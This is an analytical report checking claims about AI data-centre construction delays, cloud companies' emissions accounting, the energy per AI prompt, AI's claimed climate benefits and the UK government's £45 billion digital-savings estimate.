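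| Source | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | 30–50% | World capacity due in 2026 that would open late |
| Currence, June | About 50% | All announced US capacity, which it thinks nobody will ever build |
| Jefferies, June | 50% | US capacity due in 2026 that was not yet under construction (12 of 24 GW) |
| SynMax | 40% | US construction sites at risk of delay |
| Smith School and Marex | 35–50% | Planned AI data centres behind schedule |
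| AlixPartners, July | 66% | Projects that people in the industry expected to face delays |
| Goldman Sachs, October | 50% | Planned capacity that may actually appear in the near term |

None of these confirms another, because a late building, one that hasn't been started and one that will never be built are different things. But they all indicate that announced dates are unreliable.

### Which projects belong in the sample?

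Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that Sightline had counted the wrong projects. By their satellite-based count, the two biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in America, excluding sites built by outside developers. They argued that Sightline's list consists mainly of large, well-publicised projects, many from newcomers, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule.

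Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. Cloudburst, a developer also in Texas, planned a 1.2 GW campus with only 50 MW due in 2026. Some public estimates put all 1.2 GW in that year, which is 24 times the capacity due.

Sightline's rules support part of this objection. Its list starts with projects announced in 2024, but SemiAnalysis says it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data centre. The list would therefore miss a site announced in 2022 to open in 2026, which has had longer to get its permits and power.

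Jefferies' figures also support the objection. The bank counted 12 GW under construction for 2026 in America alone, while Sightline counted 5 GW worldwide. But Jefferies also found that twice as much capacity was due as was under construction, so half had not been started. Sightline seems to have undercounted construction, but a large share of announced capacity was still behind schedule.

SemiAnalysis is less convincing when it blames "vibe-coded" forecasts, meaning ones assembled by AI with little checking. Its article gives no direct evidence that Sightline works this way. Sightline uses AI to collect data, but says that analysts work on the results. SemiAnalysis may itself have mixed American and worldwide figures. It gives Sightline's American figures as 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction, but Tom's Hardware reported that a third of the 12 GW was under construction, and the 5 GW looks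 like the worldwide figure.

Both firms sell their data, so each gains if customers distrust the other. SemiAnalysis pointed out that in six months its forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% for the big cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for sites they rent. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and outsiders can't inspect the model without paying.

SemiAnalysis's approach, which discounts implausible projects from the start, is better for estimating how much computing power America will have. But a council or minister who hears a developer promise to open in two years needs to know how often such promises come true, and that rate has to include the implausible projects. Sightline's list is better for this, even though its totals are too low.

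A good tracker would also follow each year's announcements for several years. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reported such a count by the data firm GlobalData. Of 583 projects announced in 2025, 526 had not reached construction, which is unremarkable for such recent projects. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that had still not begun are stronger evidence of delay.

### How 2026 has turned out

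Sightline's forecast cannot be fully checked before 31 December 2026. The lower end of its range looks likely to hold for the projects on its own list, because so much of that list had no construction under way in February. The industry as a whole has kept growing, however. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, a record that 2026 was on course to beat. CBRE found record construction in the first half of the year and a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main American markets.

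Some big projects have missed their dates. Fermi, which is building a Trump-branded campus in Texas, aimed to have about 1.1 GW running by the end of 2026, but has since told the US securities regulator that it no longer expects to, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). In April the research firm Cleanview estimated that the first buildings would open in May 2027 at the earliest, even if Fermi signed its main tenant that month. Fermi's 1.1 GW is about 7% of the 16 GW on Sightline's list for the year, so one campus can noticeably change the share that is late.

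Other delays have been short. Core Scientific, which builds data centres for the American AI chip rental firm CoreWeave, planned to deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025. Much of that was meant for a campus in Denton, Texas, where satellite images from October 2025 showed several buildings with no cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* now lists all seven buildings as running, and cites a company statement that the campus was operational by the middle of 2026.

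A project can miss its deadline and still be built quickly. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 50 MW by September 2025 and 100 MW by the end of the year. By mid-December about 25 MW was running, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026. DataOne still finished that phase in 10 or 11 months, faster than most of the industry.

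These cases are very different from Data City, yet a single percentage for "delayed" projects combines them all. A useful count would separate projects that are a few months late from those that are years late, those that have never started, and those the developer has withdrawn.

### Local opposition

Another much-quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs that tracks local opposition to data centres in the United States. Its first report, covering May 2024 to March 2025, put the value of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed at $64 billion. Only $18 billion of that was for blocked projects, and the other $46 billion was for delayed ones. These amounts are the value of what developers planned to build, not what communities have lost or saved.

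Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition" among projects. SemiAnalysis replied that most of the projects opponents defeat had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, so they were never going to open in 2026. It made the same point about moratoriums, which at least 12 American states had considered by April. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 MW planned.

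Opposition can still stop a funded project. The Week reported in October that Google had halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate on 21 January 2025. They said they intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The $500 billion target is not due until January 2029. The companies gave no date for spending all of the $100 billion, so that target cannot be checked. Latitude Media reported in February 2026 that Stargate was not sharing its construction timelines.

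An outsider therefore has to check the sites. The most advanced is in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. Epoch compared six estimates of each building's capacity, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would make up the 1.2 GW. SynMax used a thermal drone to confirm that the first two were running while work continued on the third and fourth (*Vulcan Weekly Research*).

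Winter weather damaged the liquid cooling at Abilene in January 2026 and took the data centres offline for a few days. OpenAI and Oracle had been discussing an expansion of the site to 2 GW since mid-2025, but dropped the plan in March after financing disputes and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its own needs, according to Powerstack, Sightline's newsletter. The two companies said their agreement for 4.5 GW elsewhere was unchanged.

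At Epoch's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the full 1.2 GW at Abilene would cost about $36 billion, or 7% of the $500 billion, which would pay for nearly 17 GW. Stargate has other sites under way, including a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, but it would need several more campuses as big as Abilene to get near its target. SynMax's satellite study also reported possible delays at Stargate sites in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, which OpenAI denied.

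The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, is in the most trouble. Its developer first planned two gas power plants and asked the state to treat each as a minor source of pollution, a category capped at 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It proposed emissions limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and found the proposed limits too close to the 250-ton cap to enforce. The state received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing.

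In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review, which made it impossible to meet the contract's delivery date of 15 August 2026.

Oracle told investors on 10 June that it would hand over the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later SemiAnalysis used these public filings to estimate a 2029 handover. By October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company contractually when events outside its control prevent it from delivering. The filings were a better guide than Oracle's statement, although the notice doesn't prove the 2029 date.

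### Nscale and CoreWeave in Britain

In March 2026 the Guardian checked some of Britain's promised sites. It reported that Nscale's £1.9 billion investment had no government contract behind it, and that some of the "new" data centres credited to CoreWeave were in existing buildings.

The missing contract is less damning than it sounds, because companies don't normally need a government contract to spend their own money on their own sites. But ministers had called the money a commitment, and without a contract they can't make Nscale spend it. Nscale's Loughton site has lost Microsoft as a customer and must wait until the 2030s for grid power, so it will almost certainly miss its opening date of the end of 2026.

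In CoreWeave's case, the question is what "new" means. Servers and networks account for about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, according to Epoch, so a company could rent an old hall, fill it with new chips and still invest most of what a new site would have cost. The announced sum could then be accurate but the word "new" misleading, particularly to anyone expecting construction jobs. A checker could look for a planning application for a new building, and for spending on equipment in the tenant's accounts.

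Vantage is harder to assess. According to Latitude Media, it doesn't share its construction timelines, and neither do Amazon and Meta. Its £12 billion pledge also has no end date.

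## Can emissions and energy figures be checked?

Outsiders seldom see a data centre's meter readings, so they depend on the yearly totals that companies publish. Those totals show that the big cloud companies use far more electricity each year than the year before. They are less useful for checking emissions, because the accounting rules produce two very different figures for the same electricity. Claims about emissions that AI prevents elsewhere are weaker still, because nobody can directly measure emissions that didn't happen.

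### Two totals for the same electricity

Most large companies count their greenhouse gas emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, rules from a business association and the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. The rules divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, for instance by burning diesel in a generator. Scope 2 comes from the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain and from its products, which for a cloud company come largely from making chips, servers and building materials.

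Companies can calculate scope 2 emissions in two ways. Location-based emissions are a company's electricity use multiplied by the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based emissions subtract the clean power that the company has bought by contract or certificate. A certificate is a tradeable record that a generator put one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable power into the grid, and a company can buy it without buying the electricity.

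Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs at full power all year and uses 876,000 MWh. If the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, the location-based figure is 350,400 tonnes. If the operator buys certificates for all 876,000 MWh from solar farms on the same grid, the market-based figure is zero, even though the data centre draws the same electricity as before. Whether the purchase cut any emissions depends on whether the solar farms would have existed without it. A developer may need a 15-year contract with a data centre to borrow the money for a new solar farm, and then the buyer deserves some credit. Buying certificates from a 40-year-old dam cuts almost no emissions, because the dam would almost certainly be running anyway.

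The four largest American cloud and AI companies report gaps nearly as wide as the one in this example. The table gives their scope 2 emissions in millions of tonnes.

| Company | Period | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft | year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 |

Google's numbers come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on its parent company, and Microsoft's come from its own *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Amazon's location-based figure, the largest of the four, appears only in a footnote to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon. Meta's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025) gives a market-based total of 1,358 tonnes, about 1/4,400 of the location-based total.

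*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's 2025 emissions across all three scopes were 11.9 million tonnes with its contracts applied and 21.7 million tonnes without them. The first total rose 45% in a year, and the second rose about 39% from the 15.6 million tonnes in Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Meta now says it is reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030.

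The regional figures show where the contracts are. Microsoft's electricity in North America produced 6.3 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based one. In the Asia-Pacific region, Google's contracts removed only 16% of its location-based emissions, probably because clean power is harder to buy there. That region accounts for 15% of Google's location-based scope 2 emissions and 67% of its market-based ones.

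Neither method gives the true emissions figure. The location-based method gives no credit to a company that paid for a new wind farm, while the market-based method gives full credit to one that bought cheap certificates from an old dam. Both also use averages, so they miss the extra emissions from a gas plant that a grid operator may run to supply a new data centre. The location-based figure is better for a reader who wants to know how much power AI uses and how dirty the grids supplying it are.

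Market-based figures can also count the same clean power twice. If a wind farm sells all its certificates to Google, a nearby factory may still calculate its emissions from the ordinary grid average, which includes the wind farm. The remedy is for the factory to use a "residual mix", the average for power nobody has claimed. Europe has a full residual mix, but Alphabet acknowledges that no comprehensive one exists elsewhere, which may lead to double counting. In the United States, Amazon uses a partial one that removes only sales certified under one scheme, so Amazon and Google could report different emissions for the same amount of unmatched power in the same state.

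### "100% renewable"

Google reported that it procured 100% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025 and that its market-based emissions from purchased energy that year were 2.8 million tonnes. The two figures follow different rules. For the percentage, Google divides its total renewable power worldwide, including renewable power already in local grids, by its worldwide electricity use. For the emissions, a renewable energy certificate counts only in the market that the generator supplies, so spare wind power in Texas can't offset emissions from coal power in Asia.

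Amazon uses a similar formula, which counts the renewables already in the grid toward its renewable percentage. Microsoft's fact sheet gives 100% for what it calls direct renewable electricity, although the company matched only 34.5 million of its 37 million MWh with its own purchases and the ordinary grid mix made up the rest. These percentages are accurate but misleading, because many readers will believe that wind and solar farms supply the companies' buildings, or that the companies' electricity causes no emissions.

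Clean-power contracts also resemble the investment pledges described earlier, since they may be for plants that don't exist yet. Meta has contracts for more than 30 GW, but less than half of that capacity is generating electricity, according to Harder's *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (2026). Google signed contracts for 12 GW in 2025, but actual generation may differ because of changes and cancellations, according to a footnote in its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026).

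### When better practice looks worse

Microsoft's emissions rose by 25% in its 2025 financial year, and much of the rise came from a change in the certificates it buys. In February 2025 the company stopped buying short-term certificates that were not attached to a power contract. ESG Today's *Microsoft's Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* reports that the company called them "non-additional", meaning that they did not bring new clean power onto the grid. Its market-based scope 2 emissions rose from 259,090 tonnes to 2.7 million, while the location-based figure rose by 21%.

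Scope 2 accounts for about 60% of the increase in Microsoft's total. If its market-based electricity emissions had stayed level, the total would have grown by about 10%. With location-based figures in both years, it would have grown by about 15%. Part of the sudden rise came from Microsoft giving up a weak form of accounting, which a reader comparing only the headlines would miss. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) puts electricity at 13% of its emissions, up from nearly 2%. With the location-based figure, that share would be about 40%.

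For the same reason, the companies' growth rates are hard to rank. Harder compared Meta's 45% with 25% for Microsoft, 18% for Google and 16% for Amazon. Microsoft's year ended in June 2025, six months before the others'. ESG Dive reported that Google leaves some purchases out of the total it counts towards its goals, including certain food and goods it considers peripheral. Amazon's total includes a delivery fleet, and the company does not publish separate emissions for its cloud business, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of Amazon's footprint comes from data centres.

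### What the accountants checked

Ernst & Young reviewed the figures for Google and Amazon, and Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's. Ernst & Young gave "limited assurance" after asking questions, looking at the data systems and comparing trends, and it found nothing that needed changing. This involved much less work than a full audit, and Ernst & Young wrote that its level of assurance was "substantially lower". It also tested the numbers only against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules, so its review does not support treating a market-based total as a measure of pollution.

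An outsider can do a rough check by dividing location-based emissions by energy use. Google's 15.15 million tonnes over 44 million MWh is 0.34 tonnes per MWh, and Microsoft's ratio is 0.32. Both are close to the American grid average of about 0.35. Since both companies have most of their emissions or electricity use in North America, the totals are plausible. A ratio of 0.1 would have suggested a mistake or missing sites.

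Microsoft has now made a more precise check possible by publishing electricity use for individual locations. Its largest, at Boydton in Virginia, used more than 3 million MWh, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. That is an average of about 340 MW. Anyone with satellite images could use Epoch AI's method to estimate the site's cooling capacity and check whether it could support that load. Deloitte's review did not cover the location figures, but outsiders can test them better than any other part of the fact sheet.

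### Rewriting the rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's guidance on purchased electricity dates from 2015, and its staff are now revising it. The main proposal would have companies match clean power to their consumption hour by hour, rather than by yearly totals as they do now, and would require that the power could plausibly reach the site.

In the earlier example, the solar farms might generate for ten hours a day. Over a year they produce as many MWh as the data centre uses, so the market-based figure under the present rules is zero. With hourly matching, the operator could claim solar power for only ten hours in 24. In the other 14 hours, it would use 511,000 MWh of grid power a year, producing 204,400 tonnes of emissions. To reduce that figure, the operator would have to buy batteries, buy wind or nuclear power, or move some computing to the daytime.

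GHG Protocol staff released these proposals on 20 October 2025 and planned a second consultation for 2026, according to a paper on the website of the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting regulator. On 29 July 2026 they published the nearly 1,100 responses, from 56 countries, in the *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). STX Group, which trades environmental certificates and so has an interest in the outcome, summed up the responses in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026) as a call for more accuracy, "but not at any cost". The second consultation is now unlikely before the second quarter of 2027, according to Nellissery and Todea's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (2026).

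Companies will therefore go on using the 2015 rules for some time. The proposals in the GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* also include exemptions, a start phased over several years, and a "legacy clause" for existing contracts, which nearly all respondents supported. If the clause is adopted, a company could combine old contracts matched yearly and new ones matched hourly in the same total. GHG Protocol staff are also working on a separate report of what a purchase changes on the grid, which would address additionality. Neither of the present methods measures this.

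### The energy in one prompt

In August 2025 Google researchers estimated that Gemini, the company's AI assistant, uses 0.24 watt-hours to answer the median text prompt, about what a television uses in nine seconds (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). The median is the middle value when all the prompts are in order of energy use. The researchers counted the AI chips at work, the computers that host them, machines standing idle in case demand rises, and overheads such as cooling. An estimate that covered only the working chips would have been lower.

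The figure is also limited to the energy used to run a finished model for text in the Gemini apps. It leaves out training, images and video, and the AI answers in Google's search results. Google describes it as an analysis for May 2025 that may change as models and users' habits change, and says nobody has independently verified it. The figure is plausible and the researchers explained their method, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to Google's machines.

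A median also gives very little information about a total. Suppose that 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other ten, such as long research tasks, use 20 watt-hours each. The median is 0.24, but the 100 prompts use about 222 watt-hours, an average of 2.2. If the ten long tasks used 200 watt-hours each, the total would be about nine times as large, but the median would stay the same. To calculate Google's total, a checker would need the mean energy per prompt and the number of prompts.

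The same researchers found that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, and its carbon footprint 44-fold. The carbon footprint fell further because the electricity was cleaner, partly through the company's purchases of clean energy. Over roughly the same period, growth in Google's electricity use sped up from 27% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The prompts in the study probably account for little of this growth. Google would have to answer about five billion median prompts a day for them to reach even 1% of the energy it used in 2025.

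Independent researchers can estimate AI's total power use from the hardware. Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used the number of AI chips in service to estimate that AI systems drew between 7 and 12 GW in 2024, or 11% to 20% of the world's data-centre demand. A later paper by de Vries-Gao put AI's emissions in 2025 at between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. These estimates include training, video and everything else that runs on the chips, so they can't be used to check Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours. They are also rough, with the top of the emissions range nearly two and a half times the bottom.

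### Official data

Government statistics could narrow that range, but the US has few so far. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has been running three pilot surveys of data centres, in Texas, in Washington state, and in northern Virginia and the District of Columbia. Companies take part voluntarily and need to report on only one site each. In April 2026 the agency told two senators that it would follow the pilots with a compulsory survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. It expected to finish the pilots by 30 September 2026, after which it must publish a draft of the new survey for comment.

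Until the results come out, outsiders have few ways to find out what a single American data centre consumes, because of the confidential contracts and non-disclosure agreements described earlier. Even a compulsory survey may not reveal what individual sites consume, because statistical agencies often publish only totals. Those totals would still test the industry's claims as a whole and show whether de Vries-Gao's range is too high or too low.

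### Emissions that AI is supposed to prevent

Avoided emissions are an estimate of the emissions that would have occurred without a product, so they always depend on a comparison with an imagined case. Technology companies often weigh them against their own carbon footprints. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a study for the campaign network Beyond Fossil Fuels, the Australian clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) collected 154 statements from eight prominent sources claiming that AI reduces emissions. Joshi recorded what kind of AI each statement concerned and what evidence it cited.

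| Strongest evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic paper | 26% |
| Corporate publication | 29% |
| News media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Only four of the 154 claims were about consumer generative AI, meaning general chatbots such as ChatGPT. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft guide, and one was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code faster, which is not a measured cut in emissions. The other 150 were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or recognises objects in satellite images.

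This mismatch is the strongest part of the study. Joshi cites scenarios from the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. If the benefits come from small forecasting models and most of the electricity goes to chatbots, a company can have the benefits without building the chatbots' data centres, and grouping both under "AI" hides that choice.

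The count of four depends on the definitions. Joshi put narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, in the traditional group, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear. The sample is also narrow. Four of the eight sources are Microsoft's, and two are chapters of one report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. The other two are Google's 2025 environmental report and an academic paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. Joshi has published the full spreadsheet, so a critic could reclassify the claims using other definitions.

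### Is 74% "unproven"?

Joshi's findings also circulated as a headline that 74% of the claims are "unproven". That figure covers all the claims outside the 26% that cite published academic papers. It includes claims that cite unpublished papers, institutions or a company's own data, some of which may be good evidence.

The study measured what the documents cited and did not test whether their claims were true. An energy company might have cut its fuel use with AI without publishing a paper about it. A claim can also cite a published paper and still be wrong, for example if the paper describes a simulation and the claim describes a power station. Joshi did not assess the computer models behind the largest claims, of savings in the billions of tonnes, and argued only that their foundations looked weak. Joshi also wrote that the results do not suggest AI will have no climate benefits.

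It is accurate to say that 74% of the claims cite no published academic paper. Calling those claims "unproven" is also accurate, but misleading, because readers will think that somebody tested all the claims and the other 26% passed. The study's backers have an interest too. Joshi writes in *The AI climate hoax*, a post introducing the study, that six organisations "supported" the work, including Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth, which campaign against fossil fuels. That is a reason to check the spreadsheet, but it doesn't make the count wrong.

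### The 5 to 10% claim

The best-known figure in this field is the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Google attributed it to "research" and compared the saving with the European Union's total annual emissions. Fortune and several published papers repeated it, and Google used it again in April 2025 in policy proposals for the EU.

Joshi followed the links to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its "experience with clients". Companies that hire consultants to reduce their emissions are probably not typical of the world's farms, steelworks and households. The estimate is also older than ChatGPT, so it can't have allowed for the electricity that generative AI now uses. BCG also has an interest in the answer because it sells this kind of work.

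The claimed 5% cut in global emissions isn't due until 2030, and even then nobody could test it without knowing which reductions to credit to AI. Its size also makes it hard to believe. The world emits more than 50 billion tonnes a year, so 5% is at least 2.5 billion, about 60 times the reductions that Google now claims for its own products.

### What Google and the IEA say

The IEA's argument is more careful than the headlines about it. Its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, modelled both AI's electricity use and the savings AI might bring. In a video presentation, the agency argued that the potential savings far outweigh the direct emissions, even if cheaper energy leads people to use more of it, provided that governments and companies create the right conditions for AI to spread through the energy sector. Such conditions are easily lost when forecasts are repeated, as happened with the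 £47 billion estimate for the British economy.

Some of the IEA's evidence is also poor. Joshi traced its statement that AI tools could prevent up to 50% of waste in construction materials to the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no data. A minister who quoted that figure from the IEA would be repeating a company's unsupported claim. The IEA's claim that AI cut fuel use by 5% across Carnival's cruise fleet came from a maritime website with no named authors. The IEA also cited many academic papers, so these examples don't discredit the whole report.

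Google's defence is that it publishes a method for each product and keeps refining it. In 2026 it claimed that nine products, including Nest thermostats, Google Earth and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped people cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. The previous year's total covered five products, so the two totals are not comparable. Google did make some cautious choices. For the earlier total, it counted one year's savings from solar panels instead of their lifetime savings, according to The Pantagraph's *Methodology for enabled emissions reductions*. It had also acknowledged in its *2023 Environmental Report* that a cut in one area can raise emissions in another and that estimates must account for this.

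The comparison with Google's own footprint is less cautious. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) put the 41 million tonnes at roughly three times the company's emissions. That implies a footprint of about 14 million tonnes, which looks like the narrower total that Google counts towards its goals. The ratio is 2.2 against the full market-based footprint of 18.8 million tonnes that Ernst & Young reviewed, and 1.3 against the location-based footprint of 31.2 million tonnes.

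Google also claims to have avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in its own operations and supply chain in 2025, compared with a case in which it took no action. A figure like this can grow because the company grows. If Google had not made its prompts 33 times more efficient, the same number of prompts would have used 33 times as much energy, but Google would probably not have offered so many.

### What a sound estimate needs

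Emissions claims usually don't show how much of the reduction the AI tool caused. In its 2025 report, Google wrote that Solar API, a tool that uses AI to map how much sun a roof gets, would "help enable partners" to reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times the emissions from running the tool. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes was everything the solar panels would avoid, not just the part that resulted from the tool. Many of those households would have bought panels anyway.

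To estimate the tool's effect, a researcher needs to compare towns where installers use it with similar towns where they don't. Suppose installers using the tool in 100 towns fit panels on 10,000 homes, and each home avoids 4 tonnes of emissions a year, for a total of 40,000 tonnes. In 100 similar towns without the tool, installers fit panels on 9,500 homes. The tool then accounts for 500 extra homes and 2,000 tonnes a year, a twentieth of the total. The researcher should also subtract the emissions from running the tool, making the extra panels, and generating any extra electricity that households use because it has become cheaper.

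The credit also needs to be divided, because the panel maker, the installer, the bank and the mapping company could each claim the full 2,000 tonnes, just as three organisations separately announced the same £10 billion data centre. The estimate should cover one stated period and use the same boundaries as the footprint reported beside it. To repeat the calculation, outsiders need the list of towns, the dates and the method of choosing the comparison group.

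Even a modest estimate can make a good case for a product. If Solar API caused only 1% of the 6 million tonnes of savings, it would have saved 60,000 tonnes while emitting about 1,000. That would be an excellent result for a mapping tool, though the saving equals only about 0.3% of Google's yearly footprint.

It is hardest to estimate what would have happened without a product when people have several alternatives. Google's list of nine products includes Waymo, its sister company's driverless electric taxis. A Waymo ride probably reduces emissions if it replaces a trip in a petrol car, but increases them if it replaces a walk or a bus journey. Asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled would be a start. It would be better to count journeys by each type of transport before and after Waymo arrived, and compare the change with that in similar cities.

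## Does AI in government save what ministers say it will?

Savings are measured against what would have happened otherwise, and ministers often announce them before anyone has made that comparison. The best-known British example is the £45 billion a year that officials estimated the public sector could gain by fully digitising its services. Within months, ministers were using the figure to promote AI. The estimate has no target date and leaves out the cost of digitising the services. Trials of AI in government offices so far don't come close to supporting a number that large.

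### What the £45 billion covers

The figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025. The review put "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" at over £45 billion a year but showed no calculation. The consultancy Bain & Co delivered the review for the government, according to The Stack's *HMG sees “£45 billion jackpot” if it gets IT right*. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, explained the method in an April 2025 letter to Chi Onwurah's committee. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes the letter.

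| Part of the estimate | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating public servants' work | £36 billion |
| Moving services to cheaper online channels | £4 billion |
| Reducing fraud and error | £6 billion |

The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how officials estimated the largest part. They analysed 350,000 public sector roles, estimated the value of automating or assisting the routine tasks, and scaled the result up to the rest of the public sector. Onwurah said the department had told the committee that the method assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated. On that assumption, if 100 people spend 30% of their time on routine tasks, the benefit is the pay of 30 full-time staff, with nothing deducted for unusual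 cases that people still have to handle.

The review also described the £45 billion as 4% to 7% of public spending, although a single sum should be a single percentage. Clark's letter may explain the range. It gave a low estimate of £36 billion for automation and a high estimate of £72 billion. Adding the other two parts gives totals of £46 billion and £82 billion, which are 4% and 7% of a little over £1.1 trillion, close to what the British public sector spends in a year. The 4% therefore probably refers to the £45 billion, and the 7% to a larger sum that the review left out.

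Not all of the estimated benefits are cash savings. The government said in *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer of 1 April from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), that "a sizable proportion" would be cashable, meaning that a budget could fall by that amount. A peer then asked for a breakdown of cash and non-cash benefits by department. DSIT declined to publish one in May, saying the estimate was meant "to highlight the value at stake".

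Clark wrote that officials still had to work out the cost with departments, and gave no date for the benefits beyond "the long term". According to the review, the public sector spent about £26 billion on technology in 2023, roughly 30% less than comparable organisations. Matching them would cost about £11 billion more a year, or a quarter of the £45 billion, and even that might not be enough to digitise everything.

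### How it became an AI saving

Some of the gains need no AI. The review mentions people who have to post a separate paper form to claim certain tax reliefs, and an ordinary online form would fix that. But the UK Government's press release *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* described a "bid to find £45 billion efficiency savings from technology and AI". In September 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that £36 billion would come "from using AI to simplify and automate delivery", although the review had listed simpler processes and AI as separate sources of savings. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, had told the committee in March that AI seemed to have "become synonymous with savings".

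In other ways the wording has become more cautious. The review's "over £45 billion" was a minimum, but by June 2025 ministers were writing "up to £45 billion", as in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Digital Technology* (2025). That turned the low end of Clark's range into a maximum. The most careful version is in the department's *Public Sector* (2026), an answer of 26 May 2026. Baroness Lloyd repeated the £45 billion, along with a finding that AI could cut "baseline spend" by 31%, and called this "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving".

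That description is fair, but the press releases give a different impression. A reader who sees "£45 billion efficiency savings from technology and AI" will probably think the government expects to spend £45 billion less.

### The Treasury and the committee

The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the Spending Review of 11 June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years and was the obvious place for any money it was counting on. When an MP asked why, HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025) called the figure "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" and pointed to a different target, savings and efficiencies of at least 5% in every department by 2028–29. Leaving the £45 billion out was prudent, since departments can't spend potential benefits, but it also means that no department has to deliver it.

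Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in October 2025 that most public spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, so a cash saving of £45 billion would need large cuts to one or the other (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). If a public employee costs £50,000 a year, £36 billion is the cost of 720,000 people, more than the civil service employs. Davies thought that improving services by the same value within existing budgets was "more achievable".

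Davies put the efficiency savings in departments' published plans at £8 billion or £9 billion, "a much more reasonable figure". The Institute for Fiscal Studies counted almost £14 billion of planned efficiency gains by 2028–29, including £9 billion in the NHS. Both totals include savings of all kinds, so the savings from technology must be smaller. The totals are what departments have agreed to attempt, though they don't disprove an estimate with no date.

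Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, was less critical of the method, telling the committee that it was "perfectly good", but also "a guess". Gilbert expected some large, easy gains at first, then many small ones, where a team might take a year and a half to save 1%. Gilbert said nobody would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved.

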